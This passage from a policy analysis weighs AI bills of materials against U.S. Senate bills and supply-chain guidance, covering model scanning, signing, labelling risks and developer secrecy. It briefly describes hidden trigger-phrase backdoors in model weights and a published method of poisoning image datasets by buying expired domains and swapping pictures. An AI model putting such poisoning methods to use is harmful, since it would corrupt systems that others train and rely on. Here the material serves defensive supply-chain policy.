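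Scanning models helps, but Kellas and colleagues found that scanners both missed malicious models and flagged harmless ones. Protect AI, a security company that sells scanning tools, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. This isn't a count of attacks, because "suspicious" covers much that is harmless.

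No comparable figure for model signing seems to have been published since the new tool appeared. Schorlemmer and colleagues earlier compared four repositories, including Hugging Face, and found that signatures were common only on Maven Central, a repository of Java libraries that requires them. If that pattern holds for models, a repository rule requiring signatures will increase signing more than a better tool will.

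### The documents set against the bills

The table shows how the three documents devoted to AI supply chains cover the risks listed in both Senate bills. "In detail" means the document gives specific fields or countermeasures, and "named only" means it mentions the subject without giving either.

| Risk | G7 ingredient list | Allied supply-chain guidance | Coalition for Secure AI paper |
|---|---|---|---|
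| **2024 bill** | | | |
| Collecting, cleaning and labelling data | Named only | In detail | In detail |
| Remote or foreign labelling workers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Documentation and provenance of data | In detail | In detail | In detail |
| Human feedback that refines a model | Named only | Absent | In detail |
| Large open datasets and their repositories | Named only | In detail | In detail |
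| Sensitive proprietary data | In detail | In detail | In detail |
| **2026 bill** | | | |
| Theft of models or other technology | Absent | Named only | Named only |
| Sabotage of data, models, libraries or computing | Named only | In detail | In detail |
| Foreign governments as the thieves or saboteurs | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reports on hostile foreign activity | Absent | Absent | Absent |

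The clearest gap in the guidance concerns the workers who label data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of inaccurate labels but not of risks from the people who write them. The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to addressing those risks. It notes that human reviewers might introduce errors by accident or on purpose, but its advice on feedback covers outsiders who feed a model misleading responses, not paid reviewers. The British code adds a little by saying that developers should record human feedback among the sources of their training data.

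The gap may reflect who wrote the documents. Cybersecurity agencies and software companies know a lot about files and networks, but they see labelling as a purchasing or employment matter. None of the three documents explains how to check a labelling contractor's work, for instance by having a second contractor label some of the same items and comparing the results. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill S.4230 would have required a convener to consider the subject.

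The omission of foreign governments is less serious. The allied agencies and the coalition describe sabotage at length without saying who might commit it, but most of their precautions work whoever the attacker is. The attacker's identity matters more for deciding how much to spend, since a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee or wait for years. A buyer may also want to avoid suppliers from certain countries. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a field for country of origin, but warn that modern datasets often draw on so many countries that no single answer would be accurate.

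All three documents cover software libraries, which the 2024 bill left out. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed it also unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

### Where AI differs from ordinary software

AI differs from ordinary software in ways that affect what participants in a new process could agree on and how useful that agreement would be.

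An expert who suspects a program can find the suspicious lines in its code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The Coalition for Secure AI explains that a model's knowledge is spread across countless connections, and that a hidden behaviour may stay dormant until a particular phrase triggers it. Because no test can show that a model is free of hidden behaviours, it is harder for participants to agree on controls, including how much testing is enough.

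A buyer who distrusts an ordinary SBOM can scan the program and compare the results. No tool can recover the full list of training datasets from a model's weights, though researchers can sometimes tell whether a particular text was used. A supplier who leaves an embarrassing dataset out of its records is therefore unlikely to be caught. Partly for this reason, companies will agree more readily to keep such records, but buyers have less reason to trust them.

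Datasets can also change after publication. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the pictures stay on other people's websites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2022 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two such datasets for $60. Checking each picture against a published hash would expose the swap, but it would also reject pictures that the site's owner had only resized.

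This difference slows agreement but causes little conflict, because everyone who uses a dataset wants to know which version they have. Participants would mainly argue about technical questions, such as whether to identify a dataset by hash, version or date, much as NTIA's participants argued about component names. Recording the address and date of collection, as the British code calls for, is a practical start.

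One advantage of having so few firms make leading models is that a convener could bring them all together. If the developer of a widely used model published good records, thousands of companies that build on that model could copy them into their own lists. Persuading a few leading developers would therefore do far more than persuading the same number of small firms.

But each of those developers also has more power to hold out. NTIA's participants could ignore a reluctant software company because there were many others. If the most popular AI developers refused to fill in a list of their training data, the list would be of little use to the companies that rely on those developers. Some important developers would also be hard to invite, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish open models that many others fine-tune. A process set up mainly to resist Chinese espionage, as the 2026 bill intends,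 would be unlikely to include Chinese companies.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle, because a list of training data reveals much more about a product than a list of software components does. Competitors could copy the selection, and authors whose books appear on it could sue. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Secrecy may be increasing. In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and were particularly secretive about training data. The compilers changed the questions and the set of companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

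Secrecy makes agreement on a full public list of data unlikely, but companies could still agree to more limited disclosure. A developer could show its data records only to a regulator, as with the form in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. It could also answer a buyer's narrow questions without revealing the whole list, which would cover much of what the buyer needs. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants an AI system built only on data collected under privacy law. The supplier could sign a statement that the system meets this requirement or hire an outside assessor to confirm it.

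### Should supply or demand come first?

Friedman and Leiserson ask whether governments should first agree on what an AIBOM contains or first require suppliers to have one. Agreeing on the contents gives toolmakers something definite to build. But if no customers are asking for AIBOMs, the talks may seem academic, drag on, and lose key participants.

Requiring AIBOMs first would create demand but not consistency. One customer might insist on 15 fields and another on 40, under different names, so a supplier would have to prepare the same information repeatedly. That would give industry a good reason to oppose AIBOMs altogether.

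The memo proposes that a working group choose the minimum fields while buyers require suppliers only to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it, in whatever form their records take. Such requirements have precedents. The payment-card industry already makes companies keep an inventory of software components without specifying its format, and Congress has required federal contractors to certify that they don't use chips from three named Chinese companies.

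Friedman and Leiserson also include draft wording for a law that would give an official 540 days to produce the minimum fields with a multi-stakeholder group, then 180 days to have them written into purchasing rules, or about two years in total. The draft sets a deadline and a use for the finished document, which the Senate's supply-chain clauses do not. They would prefer an independent civil society organisation to run the talks. This could reassure companies that distrust regulators, though Friedman and Leiserson's own institute is a nonprofit that convenes such groups.

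The history of SBOMs partly supports their plan, because NTIA's participants had a definition ready when the 2021 executive order created demand. But demand didn't make the lists accurate, and it might not for AI either. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a buyer can easily check whether an ingredient list exists and is well formed, and that any difference between the list and the product could count as a breach of contract. This approach works for a library, which the buyer can find in the program, but much less well for a dataset, because the buyer has no reliable way to discover that the list is wrong.
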